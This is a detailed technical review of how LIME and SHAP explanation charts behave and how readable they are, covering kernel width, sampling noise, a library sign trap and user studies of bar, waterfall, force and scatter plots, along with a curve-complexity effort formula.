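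For images, the library keeps the most important patches and can grey out the rest. By default, it shows only patches that count towards the class and leaves out those that count against it.

### Choosing the kernel width

The kernel width sets the size of the neighbourhood in which the surrogate has to imitate the model. The default neighbourhood for a table is wide. Under the default settings with bins, a copy that shares no bin with the input still has a weight of 0.41, compared with 1 for a copy that shares every bin. This holds for any number of features, because the default width grows with that number.

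Turning off the bins is not enough to make the explanation local, because by default the library centres the copies on the average of the data and uses the kernel to give more weight to those near the input. For the small model, sampling around the input instead gives quite different bars.

| Setting | Bar for x1 | Bar for x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes, copies centred on the input | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Slopes, copies centred on the data average, default width | 0.62 | 0.24 |
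| Slopes, copies centred on the data average, very wide kernel | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Default bins and default width | 0.30 | −0.03 |

The slopes are per unit of the feature, not per standard deviation. In the second row, the weighted copies are centred about halfway between the data average and the input, so the slopes describe the model there. In the third row, the slopes are those of the two partial dependence curves. All four charts correctly describe some neighbourhood, but they differ on which feature matters more, and a reader who sees only one cannot tell which neighbourhood it describes.

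*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) showed that the width can even remove a feature from the chart. The model was 10·x1 − 10·x2, which left eight other features unused. The paper used a version of LIME that keeps the bins but measures distance on the original values. With a width of 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the model is equally steep in both features. With a width of 0.53, the coefficient of x2 disappeared. The coefficients of the eight unused features stayed at zero, apart from sampling noise.

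They found no principled rule for choosing the width. A practical precaution is to repeat the explanation at several widths and rely only on bars that keep their sign and approximate length. OptiLIME, a variant of LIME, automatically looks for a width that gives stable explanations without losing too much fit.

### Variation between runs

LIME alters the input at random, so two runs on the same prediction can give different bars, and features with similar coefficients can swap places. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argued that users should consider this uncertainty when deciding whether to trust an explanation. Fixing the random seed makes the chart reproducible but hides the variation.

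In Garreau and von Luxburg's theory, the typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so halving it takes four times as many runs of the model. They recommend using as many copies as possible. In their experiments, they usually ran LIME 100 times on the same input and plotted the spread of each coefficient. If the model is fast enough, this chart is better than a single set of bars.

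Other researchers have tried to measure or remove this variation. *GLIME* (2023) cites statistical stability indices, which score how well repeated LIME runs agree, and S-LIME, which uses a statistical test to decide how many copies are enough. Ordinary LIME wastes much of its computation on distant copies that it then gives little weight. *GLIME* builds the kernel into the sampling, so it draws more copies close to the input and estimates the same surrogate with less noise. It also found that LIME's explanation of an image depends on the reference, the content that replaces the hidden patches. Drawing more copies removes neither this dependence nor the jump at the edge of a bin.

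*Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) surveys the many later variants, including C-LIME, which is designed to give consistent explanations of health risks over time, and BMB-LIME, which models local curvature and uncertainty. Because so many versions are in use, a chart labelled "LIME" should include the version and settings used to produce it.

### Shrunken coefficients

The ridge penalty pulls every coefficient towards zero, so in principle LIME's bars are too short. The effect depends on how large the penalty is relative to the total weight of the copies. In the small model with default settings, the penalty of 1 shortens the bars by only about 0.2%, because the total weight of the 5,000 copies is much larger. Garreau and von Luxburg found no visible difference between the default penalty and no penalty, while a penalty of 1,000 clearly shrank the coefficients. A narrow kernel increases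 the penalty's effect because it gives the copies little total weight.

Selbæk and Hammer concluded instead that the ridge penalty shrinks LIME's contributions. When they rebuilt models' predictions from the contributions, the contributions had the right pattern but were too small. Their runs used 1,000 copies, no bins and otherwise default settings. With that many copies, a penalty of 1 should still be comparatively small, so it may not be the main cause. The wide default neighbourhood could also be responsible, because if a feature's effect rises and then falls, a straight line fitted across the whole range is nearly flat, even without a penalty. Refitting without the penalty would show which explanation is right. Rescaling the contributions recovered much of the lost accuracy, so the relative lengths of LIME's bars are more trustworthy than their absolute lengths.

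### The fit score

LIME computes two numbers that help check how well its surrogate matches the model. The first is R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces across the weighted copies. The second is the surrogate's prediction for the original input, which should be close to the model's. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed showing users an estimate of how faithful the explanation is. The library stores both numbers, but its documented display options cover only the model's predictions, so readers have to look up the two checks themselves.

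For the small model with default bins, R² is only about 0.06, and the surrogate predicts 0.21 where the model gives 0.10. A reader who saw either the low R² or the gap between the two predictions would have reason not to rely on the chart, which otherwise looks normal.

The score can also fall while the bars stay the same. If the copies are centred on the input, the slopes are 0.2 and 0.5 however widely the copies are spread. But R² falls from 0.97 to 0.54 when the copies' weighted standard deviation in each direction rises from 0.1 to 0.5, because the interaction matters more farther from the input. A reader can therefore use the score to judge how far from the input the bars still apply.

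MATLAB's LIME plot shows both the model's prediction and the surrogate's. Comparing them is an easy check, but a weaker one than R², because a surrogate can match the model at one point and still have the wrong slopes. Even a high R² has limits, because it measures the fit on LIME's artificial copies, which may not resemble real cases.

### A sign trap in the library

When the model predicts an amount instead of a class, LIME's code stores the coefficients twice, with the correct signs under label 1 and with every sign reversed under label 0. A regression model has only one output, and programmers usually count from zero, so it is natural to read label 0 by mistake. For the small model with the copies centred on the input, this mistake would make both positive slopes negative.

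Selbæk and Hammer made this mistake while developing their software. Their reconstructed predictions moved in the opposite direction from the model's and were worse than predicting the mean. To catch the mistake, they now use an automatic test that runs LIME on a model known to rise with one feature and checks that the coefficient is positive. *Source code for lime_tabular*, from the explanation library DIANNA, reads the correct set of coefficients. LIME's function for returning the explanation as a list ignores the label for regression models, so the mistake mainly affects people who read the stored coefficients directly, for example to draw their own charts.

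## What readability means and what tests with readers have found

How easy a chart is to read depends on the drawing, the reader and what the reader wants to find out. A SHAP scatter plot of 3,000 patients can show at a glance that the model's risk estimate rises with age, but it is a poor way to find out how much age contributed to one patient's prediction, because that patient's dot looks like all the others. A bar chart of that patient's SHAP values shows the contribution in seconds, but it shows nothing about other ages. A reader unfamiliar with log-odds may misread both charts.

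In *PREVis*, Cabouat, He and colleagues (2024) argue that readability depends on all three of these, and that earlier definitions were too narrow. One definition, from research on network diagrams, covers how easily people find what they are looking for, but not whether they can make sense of it. Another, from research on stacked area charts, covers how well the drawing supports perception, but does not mention a reader. They also cite a study of ordinary scatter plots in which the design and the number of dots affected speed and accuracy differently depending on the task. A score computed only from the dots therefore describes the display, and a plot with a good score may suit one question but not another.

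Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *See What I Mean?*, divide the reader's work into perceiving, comprehending and interpreting the marks. With the bow-tie of dots for x1 in the small model, a reader has to see the individual dots, then work out that their heights are contributions counted from a baseline, and then conclude that the effect of x1 depends on another feature. Labarta and colleagues use "readability" only for the second step and call the ease of seeing the marks "legibility". Cabouat and colleagues use "readability" to cover the first two steps.

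### Four scales for one chart

PREVis is a questionnaire for people who have just used a chart to answer a few questions. It has 11 statements, grouped into four scales. For each statement, people choose one of seven levels of agreement, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or answer that they don't know.

| Scale | Statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 3 | "It is obvious for me how to read this visualization" |
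| Layout | 3 | "I don't find this visualization crowded" |
| Reading values | 3 | "I can easily find specific elements in this visualization" |
| Reading patterns | 2 | "I can clearly see data features", such as a trend or an outlier |

To build the questionnaire, Cabouat and colleagues collected words about readability from earlier studies and from 29 visualization experts, and wrote 39 candidate statements. After interviewing 11 people, they revised the list to 29 statements. They then asked 1,758 people to rate one of six charts on all 29, and used factor analysis to find groups of statements whose ratings rose and fell together. Four groups gave the most meaningful result, and the final questionnaire keeps two or three statements from each.

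A new sample of 148 people then rated three network diagrams that ranged from tidy to tangled. The diagrams came out in the expected order on all four scales. The layout scale had the highest correlation, 0.74, with clutter measures that a program computed from the drawings. This suggests that a formula might be able to score layout, although the result covers only three diagrams of one type.

Researchers average the ratings within each scale, but Cabouat and colleagues advise against averaging the four scales together. The scales correlate, so an overall average would have some meaning, but it would hide the cases in which they disagree, and those cases show what needs fixing. In the large survey, people gave an unfamiliar type of family-tree chart the lowest score of the six for understanding, but rated its layout above that of a pie chart and of a line chart with 18 categories. Suppose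 one chart scores 2 for understanding and 6 for layout, and another scores 6 and 2. Both average 4, but the first needs a better explanation and the second needs fewer marks.

There seem to be no published PREVis ratings of SHAP scatter plots. Ratings on the understanding scale would probably depend on whether readers know that a dot's height shows a feature's contribution to the prediction, measured from the baseline and often in log-odds. Readers could also rate a plot as easy to understand while misreading it, since even the SHAP library's own guide confuses heights with predictions in one passage.

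The layout scale would depend on the number, size and transparency of the dots, and on extras such as the histogram and the colour bar. A few thousand opaque dots merge into a solid patch, so readers need the histogram to see how densely the cases are packed inside it. A measure such as covered area would most naturally belong to this scale.

The criterion of reading values is harder to apply. A reader who can find a particular dot can estimate its height against the axis, but when the model has interactions, as in the plot for x1, dots with the same feature value have different heights. A low rating on this criterion could reflect the interaction in the model, and no redesign of the plot would fix that without hiding the interaction.

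SHAP scatter plots should do best on reading patterns, because a trend like the one in the plot for x1 is obvious. In the plot for x2, however, the only pattern is the spread of the dots, and some readers might not think of spread as a data feature, since the examples PREVis gives are a minimum, an outlier and a trend. An experimenter could reword the statement, but Cabouat and colleagues warn that a reworded scale needs new validation.

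### Ratings, answers, seconds and eye movements

PREVis measures how readable people find a chart, and Cabouat and colleagues intend it to supplement other measures. The most common of these is task accuracy, the share of questions that people answer correctly. It reflects a chart's purpose more directly, but it also depends on more than how well people read the chart. People who already believe that high blood pressure is dangerous can answer a question about it correctly without looking at the plot. A question that requires adding several SHAP values also tests arithmetic.

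Response time can show a difference between two charts that people read equally accurately, but long times are hard to interpret. *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023) compared SHAP plots with written explanations of the same predictions. Among people who saw the plots, those who took longer were less confident in their answers and not significantly more accurate. The paper suggests that extra time with the plots may confuse people, but people who were unsure may simply have taken longer. The drop in confidence was small, at less than 3% per extra minute by the reported coefficient.

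Eye tracking records where people look and for how long. It could show, for example, whether readers of a SHAP scatter plot ever look at the vertical axis label. The equipment is demanding to use, and participants may find it invasive. Where people look also depends heavily on the question they are trying to answer. Cabouat and colleagues cite a study in which eye movements followed the task more closely than they followed the most eye-catching parts of the chart.

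Each measure has a different weakness, so experiments are more informative when they collect several. The most worrying chart is one that people rate highly and read quickly but interpret wrongly, because neither ratings nor reading times would reveal the problem.

### Labels that software cannot read back

Zia and Malik found broken word labels in SHAP and LIME charts, a problem that affects readers before they get to the data. Their text-recognition test needed no human readers. It used 200 labels per language, taken from simple classifiers that detect hateful or offensive posts. They chose words and short phrases with large attributions because these are the ones that appear on the charts.

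If software drew the English label "income" backwards, as "emocni", correcting it would take six edits. The word has six letters, so the character error rate would be 1.

The table gives the rates for two versions of Matplotlib, the Python library that draws the charts. The workaround, a common one, is to join the letters and reverse their order before passing the label to Matplotlib. The last column is the recognition program's error rate on correctly drawn, enlarged words.

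| Language | Old version, default | Old version, workaround | New version, default | New version, workaround | Correctly drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.820 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.839 | 0.021 |
| Persian | 0.838 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.815 | 0.019 |
| Hebrew | 0.842 | 0.131 | 0.147 | 0.838 | 0.236 |
| Urdu | 0.979 | 0.998 | 0.344 | 0.981 | 0.374 |

The attribution values were correct throughout. Zia and Malik's own repair replaces only the drawn labels and doesn't change the model, the SHAP values, the LIME coefficients or the order of the features. With this repair, error rates fell to about the level in the last column or lower in every language, under both versions of Matplotlib.

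The workaround never helped with Urdu, because it substitutes characters missing from the font for Urdu's usual sloping script. Since the June 2026 version, Matplotlib has put right-to-left text in the correct order itself. Code that still uses the workaround now reverses the text twice, so labels that were correct before the update come out backwards, with no error message.

These rates measure what a program can recover, and a person may do better. Hebrew letters don't join, so a reversed Hebrew label still has intact letters, and a Hebrew speaker could probably spell it out, much as an English speaker can with "emocni". In Urdu the software also separated letters that should join. The two default rates, 0.842 and 0.979, are close, but a human reader would probably find the Urdu labels much harder to read. Zia and Malik did not test native readers, and they note that such a study is needed.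 Their repair also leaves the charts running from left to right, so a right-to-left reader reaches the label in a bar chart last.

### Bars, waterfalls and force plots

Even when the labels are legible, the choice of chart may affect readability. The SHAP library offers three common displays for a single prediction. A bar chart draws each feature's SHAP value from a shared zero line. A waterfall plot places the same bars end to end, from the baseline to the prediction. A force plot puts them in one horizontal strip, with positive contributions on the left and negative ones on the right, meeting at the prediction. Waterfall and force plots therefore show that the values add up from the baseline to the prediction, which a bar chart does not.

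Collaris and colleagues tested whether this extra information helps people. They recruited participants online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and showed them explanations of a model that predicted Boston house prices from 12 features. Each person saw two houses, each with a different one of the three displays, and answered the same nine questions about both. The first experiment had 267 participants and a follow-up had 279.

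Two questions were basic, such as which feature contributed most. Four were about direction: which features raised or lowered the price, how features ranked within each of those groups, what would happen if the model ignored a feature, and what would happen if a feature's value increased. Three were about adding contributions together, such as finding the joint effect of two features on the price.

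The published regression coefficients from the first experiment imply the following chances that a typical participant answered a question correctly.

| Type of question | Bar chart | Waterfall plot | Force plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 87% | 88% | 77% |
| Direction | 44% | 47% | 44% |
| Addition | 49% | 56% | 40% |

Bar charts and waterfall plots did about equally well. There was no significant difference between them in the first round. In the second round, the waterfall plot did slightly better on direction and addition, and its lead on addition is what one would expect.

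People did worse with force plots, mainly when they saw them first. The gap disappeared in the second round, when everyone with a force plot had already used one of the other displays. That practice may have helped them read the force plot. Basic questions also took longer to answer with force plots. A force plot is a horizontal strip, while the bars in the other two displays are stacked vertically, so Collaris and colleagues caution that unfamiliarity with the layout may explain part of the difference.

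The type of question mattered far more than the display. Even with a bar chart, people got fewer than half of the questions about direction right. This was partly because of one question, which asked what happens to the predicted price if a certain feature increases. The correct answer was that you cannot tell, but 91% of participants expected the price to rise or fall. As in the small model, a feature can have a negative SHAP value at a point where raising it would raise the output. Collaris and colleagues suspect that people fell back on common sense, for example that more crime means cheaper houses.

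Redesigning the bars can't solve this, because they don't contain the necessary information. A SHAP scatter plot helps more because it shows how SHAP values vary with the feature across many cases, but a reader may still have to guess which dots resemble the case in question.

Scores were also low on a question that asked people to select the smallest, or "minimal", set of features that would put the price above a given amount. Collaris and colleagues found that 52% would have been correct if the question had not included the word "minimal". Leaving out this question and the one about increasing a feature did not change the main comparison between displays.

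The follow-up experiment tested a new waterfall plot that ran from top to bottom instead of bottom to top, and a new force plot with positive contributions on the right, as in the other displays. Neither change brought a notable gain. Scores were slightly lower than in the first experiment on the basic questions and slightly higher on direction, but the two experiments had different participants, so these small differences may come from the people rather than the designs. Collaris and colleagues recommend avoiding force plots for single predictions, and tentatively suggest plain bar charts because they are simpler.

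They also expected experienced readers to benefit more from the complex displays, but found hardly any evidence of this. This seems to conflict with the idea that readability depends on the reader. However, the participants rated their own skills and were all graduates, so the experiments could not show how people with little education or no practice with charts would do.

### Six drawings of the same attributions

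Collaris and colleagues compared displays from one library, while Kaufman and colleagues, in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, compared displays from five explanation tools. Each of the 438 participants, most of whom had no expertise in machine learning, saw one of six displays. The displays explained a model that recommended granting or refusing loans based on five features. For each applicant, participants had to say what the model had decided, which feature mattered most, and which features pushed towards yes or no. The comprehension score is the number of correct responses over seven scenarios.

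| Display | What it shows | Comprehension | Trust in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME chart | two-sided bars, class probabilities and a table of values | 41.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | bars set end to end | 39.7 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | one strip of opposing contributions | 38.7 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 table | contributions as numbers in coloured rows | 36.3 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | one curve per feature, with the other features held fixed | 23.9 | 58.3 |
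| Anchors | an if-then rule that keeps the prediction the same | 23.0 | 53.9 |

Kaufman and colleagues gave all six displays the same contribution values and the same order of features for each applicant, with SHAP's order as the default. Because the experiment compared drawings rather than methods, the top row does not show that LIME is easier to understand than SHAP. The experiment also did not test how well people understand LIME's own coefficients.

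The differences among the top three are also small. Of LIME's 41.2 points, 27.8 come from telling features' positive contributions from negative ones, 7.7 from naming the model's decision and 5.7 from picking the most important feature. The total therefore mostly measures the first skill. Participants praised the LIME chart's probability bars and its table of values, neither of which depends on how LIME computes its coefficients.

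The large gap is between the four displays that give the size and direction of each contribution and the two that leave readers to infer them. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that this gap is partly due to the questions they asked. A ceteris-paribus profile shows how one applicant's prediction changes with a feature, and its designers did not mean it to rank features. However, a further experiment supports the explanation that giving readers the numbers helps them. When Kaufman and colleagues added the missing numbers to the profiles, visible under the mouse pointer, comprehension rose by 0.68 standard deviations.

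That result has some bearing on SHAP scatter plots, which also put the feature's value on the horizontal axis and leave readers to judge its importance from the shape. Readers will therefore probably do badly at ranking features with scatter plots too. The profiles' low score doesn't show how well readers can find a threshold, because the participants weren't asked to find one.

Force plots did nearly as well as waterfall plots in the loan experiment, but did worse at first in the house-price experiment. This may be because the loan model had five features and the house-price model had 12, and a force plot with fewer segments is less cramped. That explanation is a guess, since neither experiment varied the number of features.

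People who understood the model better tended to trust it less (the correlation was −0.28), mainly because they noticed that it treated men and women differently. Trust rose when Kaufman and colleagues made the model fairer. It also rose slightly when they left the model alone but made its bias harder to notice in the display, so high trust doesn't show that a chart is readable.

### Feeling that one understands

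Kaufman and colleagues also asked people how well they thought they had understood. The correlation between felt and actual understanding was only 0.33, so felt understanding accounts for about 11% of the variance in comprehension scores. Part of the mismatch may arise because one of the three questions about felt understanding asked how likely people were to use the display to explain models to others. Someone may find a chart clear without wanting to present it.

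In the house-price experiments, people who found a display more informative tended to answer more questions correctly. But when Collaris and colleagues combined the two experiments, participants who reported more knowledge of AI rated the displays as more informative and got fewer answers right. The effect is small, but it is a reason not to rely on specialists' opinions of a chart, which are often the only evidence a developer has.

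Readers can also do better with plots they find confusing. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), eight participants who used SHAP plots complained that the plots were very confusing, with too many bars and numbers, but scored higher on one of the assignments. They also said that the changing scale had fooled them and that finding the real contributions took extra effort. SHAP's plot drew long bars even when every contribution was small, so only readers who checked the axis could tell a strong effect from a weak one. Scatter plots can have the same problem if the software fits the vertical axis to each feature separately, because a feature with tiny SHAP values then fills its frame as fully as the most important one.

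One LIME user in the same study did not understand the ranges that LIME prints beside its bars, or why features had the same range for two classes. The ranges come from LIME's bins, which do not depend on the class, but the chart does not include this explanation.

Labarta and colleagues showed 455 people heatmaps, which colour the parts of a picture that influenced a classifier, and asked whether the classifier's answer was correct. LIME was one of the three methods used to make the heatmaps. People were right 51.4% of the time, about as often as by guessing, but their average confidence was 73%.

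The study also compared three colour schemes. Participants who reported a visual impairment, most of them colour-blind, felt less confident than the other participants and found the task more effortful. A scheme designed for colour-blind readers did not reduce these differences. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups or the colour schemes. Colour may still affect reading, but a better drawing has little chance to improve the answers when nearly everyone is guessing. The task may also have been a poor test of readability, since a person can read a heatmap correctly and still be unable to tell from it whether the classifier was right.

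A high average rating for a SHAP scatter plot on the PREVis understanding scale would be weak evidence that people understand the plot. The ratings are more useful alongside questions with known answers. If the model has a published formula, such as x1 + x1·x2, researchers can calculate the exact answers from it, and readers have no prior beliefs about x1 to help them guess.

### What is known about scatter plots

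None of the experiments with bars, waterfalls and force plots included a SHAP scatter plot. Collaris and colleagues left SHAP's displays of many predictions to future work. The proposal to score SHAP scatter plots by covered area and range came from an experiment that tested the smooth curves of additive models, not dots.

The closest evidence from actual use comes from *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020). The researchers watched 11 data scientists work with a dataset on incomes, a trained model and an explanation tool. Five used SHAP, whose output included scatter plots, bar charts and explanations of single predictions, and six used an additive model with shape plots. The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they had replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age, which made the predictions spike at that value.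 In a SHAP scatter plot of age, this fault should appear as a group of unusually high dots at age 38.

Only four of the 11 noticed the problem with age. Three noticed that two features contained the same information, and one noticed that a category appeared under several names. In a later survey of 197 data scientists, few could accurately describe what the displays showed, although they had received a tutorial. Many trusted the tools too much, and some were inclined to deploy the model even when the explanations were deliberately nonsensical. More experienced data scientists did this less.

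These results are worrying because the participants were the plots' intended users. But the results don't measure the scatter plot alone, because the counts of faults found combine both tools, the SHAP users also had other displays, and the two tools explained different models. A participant who missed the spike at 38 may have misread the scatter plot or may never have looked at it closely.

In *Comparative evaluation of contribution-value plots for machine learning understanding* (2021), Collaris and van Wijk studied contribution-value plots, which are similar to SHAP scatter plots and draw a feature's contribution against its value. According to Collaris's page *Contribution-Value Plots* (2021), the design combines feature contributions with sensitivity analysis, which examines how predictions respond to changes in a feature. It was meant for data scientists, so a favourable result would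 not carry over to the general public, or to SHAP scatter plots with thousands of dots.

*FINCH* (2025) presents a tool that displays interactions among several features and tests it on people with extensive machine learning experience who all knew SHAP well. They quickly grasped how the tool selects similar cases for one feature, but all of them struggled with the display of interaction effects, and only three eventually felt they understood it. The difficulty may come from FINCH's design, since its display differs from a SHAP scatter plot. But the vertical spread in a SHAP scatter plot shows the same kind of effect, so specialists who struggled with a display built to show interactions may also struggle to read them from a scatter plot.

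*InstaSHAP* (2025) criticises the beeswarm plot, a common alternative to the scatter plot, but does not test its argument on readers. A beeswarm plot has one row of dots per feature, with SHAP values along the horizontal axis and colours for the feature's values. The paper points out that each row is a flattened scatter plot, with colour replacing the axis for the feature's values. It recommends looking at the full curves instead, or at least removing the colour. The argument is sound for finding thresholds, because people can judge a position along an axis more exactly than a shade between blue and red. For a first look at 20 features, however, one beeswarm plot is quicker to read than 20 scatter plots, so a fair test would have to include both tasks.

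Collaris and colleagues cite *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Visual Representations of SHAP Values* (Cunha and Barbosa, 2024) for the finding that default SHAP displays can confuse even people with mathematical backgrounds and a good knowledge of machine learning. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what European data-protection law requires of explanations, experts called SHAP plots of single decisions "uninformative" or "too difficult for me". One preferred written text to plots. These are opinions, and the loan experiment showed that opinions are a poor guide to how well people read the displays.

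No one appears to have published an experiment in which people read values and patterns from a SHAP scatter plot on its own and their answers are checked against a known model. Such an experiment would have to vary the number of dots and the strength of the interaction between features separately, because a plot can look crowded either when it shows too many cases or when the model gives the same feature value many different effects. Only the crowding from extra cases can be reduced without losing information about the model.

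## Scoring a curve by its bends

Kruschel and colleagues wanted a number that software could compute from a shape plot alone to predict how hard people find the plot to read. A developer could then compare the readability of two additive models without recruiting readers each time. Their proposal for SHAP scatter plots takes the same approach, so its chances of success depend partly on how well the approach worked for curves.

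### The experiment

The researchers fitted three kinds of additive model to 20 real datasets, which gave 1,120 shape plots. One kind builds its curves from splines (smooth pieces joined end to end), one from decision trees, and one from small neural networks. The same feature can appear as a gentle curve or as a staircase, depending on the model. To get a varied sample, they sorted the plots by 14 candidate measures of complexity, took 16 plots at equal intervals along each, and used 144 of these 224. They standardised the axes and removed all context, so participants saw only a line.

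They recruited 83 people online and kept the 57 who answered all five line-graph questions of a standard test correctly. These people first practised reading values, for example by finding the input at which a curve reaches an output of 10. Each of them then judged plots in three ways:

1. They ranked 16 plots by mental effort, in four rounds.
2. They chose the more demanding of two plots, eight times.
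3. They rated 32 plots on a nine-point scale that Paas published in 1992, from "very, very low mental effort" to "very, very high mental effort".

The sets of plots rotated among nine groups, so nobody judged the same plot in two tasks. Every plot received at least 12 ratings, and their average was its effort score.

### Five measures of a curve

Kruschel and colleagues started with 25 measures and ended with five. For each one, they fitted a straight line to predict a plot's average rating from it. The percentages give the share of the variation in average ratings that the line accounts for, first using the measure itself and then using ln(1 + measure).

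| Measure | Definition | Plain | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph length | distance along the curve from start to end | 61.2% | 69.4% |
| Polynomial degree | lowest degree of a polynomial that follows the curve closely | 57.5% | 73.5% |
| Visual chunks | stretches of curve between reversals of trend | 69.1% | 85.7% |
| Number of kinks | local maxima plus local minima | 73.2% | 86.4% |
| Average kink distance | mean distance between kinks, inverted so that crowded kinks score higher | 48.4% | 69.5% |

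The logarithm helps because each new kink adds less effort than the last. Without the logarithm, the line predicted too little effort for plots in the middle of the range.

A "kink" here is a point where the curve stops rising and starts falling, or the reverse, so a curve that climbs, dips and climbs again has two. The name is slightly misleading, since "kink" usually means a sharp corner. A curve that is flat up to a blood pressure of 130 mmHg and then rises steeply has no kinks by this definition, although many readers would call that corner the most important thing in the plot. The size of a turn doesn't matter, so a barely visible ripple counts as much as a swing across the whole frame.

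Kruschel and colleagues give too much weight to their finding that kinks fit better than visual chunks. They argue that it challenges the focus on chunks in earlier research on graph reading. But by the published definitions, a curve always has one more chunk than it has kinks, so a straight line would fit both counts equally well. Because the results differ, the software's two counts must not always differ by one, perhaps where a stepped curve runs flat. With the logarithm, the gap is only 0.7 percentage points.

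### Rankings and paired choices

The rankings and choices are a fairly independent check, because the people who ranked or compared a plot were not the ones who rated it. For the rankings, the table gives the average rank correlation, which is 1 when a measure puts the plots in the same order as the participant. The last row uses the average human rating in place of a measure, to show how much people agree with one another.

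| Predictor | Rank correlation | Choices right | Choices wrong | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph length | 0.688 | 78.3% | 21.7% | 0% |
| Polynomial degree | 0.717 | 73.9% | 17.8% | 8.3% |
| Visual chunks | 0.677 | 70.6% | 23.7% | 5.7% |
| Number of kinks | 0.755 | 75.4% | 15.6% | 9.0% |
| Average kink distance | 0.608 | 71.3% | 19.1% | 9.6% |
| Average human rating | 0.760 | 80.3% | 17.5% | 2.2% |

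The number of kinks did best on the rankings and came very close to the human ratings. On the paired choices, graph length predicted about 13 more of the 456 answers correctly. Kinks are counted in whole numbers, so two plots often tie and the measure then makes no prediction, whereas ties on length are very rare. With ties broken at random, kinks would get about 80% right, slightly more than length. A developer choosing between two models could sensibly compare kinks first and use length to break a tie.

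Even the average human rating disagreed with more than one choice in six, so no measure could have come near 100%. The figure of 86.4% describes averages over a dozen or more people, and averaging removes most of the disagreement between individuals. The formula therefore predicts how a group will rate a plot much better than how an individual reader will.

### The effort formula

The fitted line for kinks is

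effort = 1.724 + 1.377 · ln(1 + kinks)

For a curve with 6 kinks, ln(7) is 1.946, so the predicted effort is 1.724 + 2.680 = 4.40. Kruschel and colleagues compare this curve with two others of the same feature, each from a different model. Those have 4 and 50 kinks, which gives 3.94 and 7.14. They conclude that the curves with 4 and 6 kinks are about equally demanding and that accuracy should decide between them, while the curve with 50 may be too complex to work with.

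That is a reasonable use of the formula, whose average error is about 0.48 points. The 0.46-point difference between 4 and 6 kinks could easily be noise, but the difference between 6 and 50 could not. Going from one kink to two adds 0.56 points, whereas going from 11 to 12 adds 0.11. The formula therefore separates calm curves from jagged ones but is little help in comparing two curves of the same general kind.

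Kruschel and colleagues also suggest that developers use such a score while building a model, much as they already use a measure of prediction error. Shankar and Cohen (2026), in *Genetic Generalized Additive Models*, built a search of this type for additive models with both low error and low complexity. Their complexity penalty gives 70% of the weight to the width of the confidence intervals around the curves and 30% to the share of features in use. It does not count bends, so a wiggly curve with narrow intervals would do well on it. They did not test the penalty on readers.

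### What the ratings can support

The screening removed 26 of the 83 recruits. The formula therefore describes people who read line graphs without mistakes. Weaker readers may find the same curves harder, or may struggle with things other than kinks. Removing the labels made the comparison between curves cleaner, but it also removed much of what makes a real plot easy or hard to read. A doctor who expects risk to rise with age may understand a bumpy rising curve quickly but take much longer to understand a smooth falling one.

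Self-reported effort is a less reliable measure than it seems. In *COGAM*, Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) had earlier tried to measure the effort of reading additive models by counting visual chunks. In their main experiment, about 400 people each studied one of three explanations of a house-price model: a full additive model, a linear model with few features, or a mixture of the two. People took longer to read the full additive model and remembered it less accurately, but ratings of mental effort did not differ significantly across the three explanations. Abdul and colleagues point out that each person saw only one explanation and had nothing to compare it with. Kruschel and colleagues' participants saw dozens of curves, which probably made their ratings more sensitive, but those ratings may reflect how a curve compares with the others in the set.

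With the plots in front of them, the people who studied the full additive model gave the most accurate answers about how the price would change with a feature, even though that explanation took the most effort. A low effort score is therefore not a sign that readers will understand the model better.

The earlier work also doesn't confirm that bends slow readers down. Abdul and colleagues modeled reading times from 305 people using the number of graphs, the number of chunks and other factors, which together accounted for 34% of the variation. With the number of graphs held constant, extra chunks went with slightly *shorter* times. Because the two numbers rose almost in step in their material, they combined the two effects into one positive figure per chunk. That figure mainly reflects the extra time it takes to read more graphs. The 2024 formula leaves out this extra time because participants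 rated each plot alone, whereas the reader of a model with 20 features has 20 plots to read.

A single effort rating also mixes two things that learning research separates: intrinsic load, which comes from the information itself, and extraneous load, which comes from how it is presented. In an online experiment with climate charts, *Bridging Educational Theories of Cognitive Load to Visualization Design and Evaluation* (Cabouat, Ciccione and colleagues, 2025) found that splitting a chart into steps did not significantly change the overall effort people reported. Ratings of extraneous load, however, were lower for the charts that people found more readable. Counting the bends in a shape plot does not show whether the effort of reading them is useful. If risk really does rise, fall and rise again with age, readers need to follow both kinks to learn that. If the kinks are accidents of the training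 sample, the effort is wasted and a smoother model would be better.

### The link to reading errors

Kruschel and colleagues briefly mention a preliminary analysis in which a plot's predicted effort correlated strongly with the number of participants who misread values from it. This is the best evidence that the formula predicts more than how hard a plot feels to read. The participants had just passed a graph-reading test, so the mistakes probably came from the curves.

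The type of question may explain part of the correlation. Participants had to find an input that produces a given output, in one example while changing the input as much as possible. Kinks make this harder because a curve with many of them may reach the required height in ten places, and the reader has to find the farthest one. If the curve only rises, at most one input fits. Kinks should matter less when the reader only needs the curve's height at a given input, which is what a person uses to work out a prediction by hand. An experiment that asked both questions about the same curves would show how general the correlation is.

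### From a curve to a cloud of dots

The formula applies almost unchanged to the SHAP scatter plot of a feature with no interactions, where the dots trace a thin curve with as many kinks as the shape plot. The constants in the formula might differ because readers would be looking at dots instead of a line, often with a histogram underneath.

When features interact, a SHAP scatter plot has no single line whose bends can be counted. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) gives an example from a study of wing sections, where the dots in one SHAP plot were so scattered that the trend was hard to make out. Partial dependence curves were easier to read.

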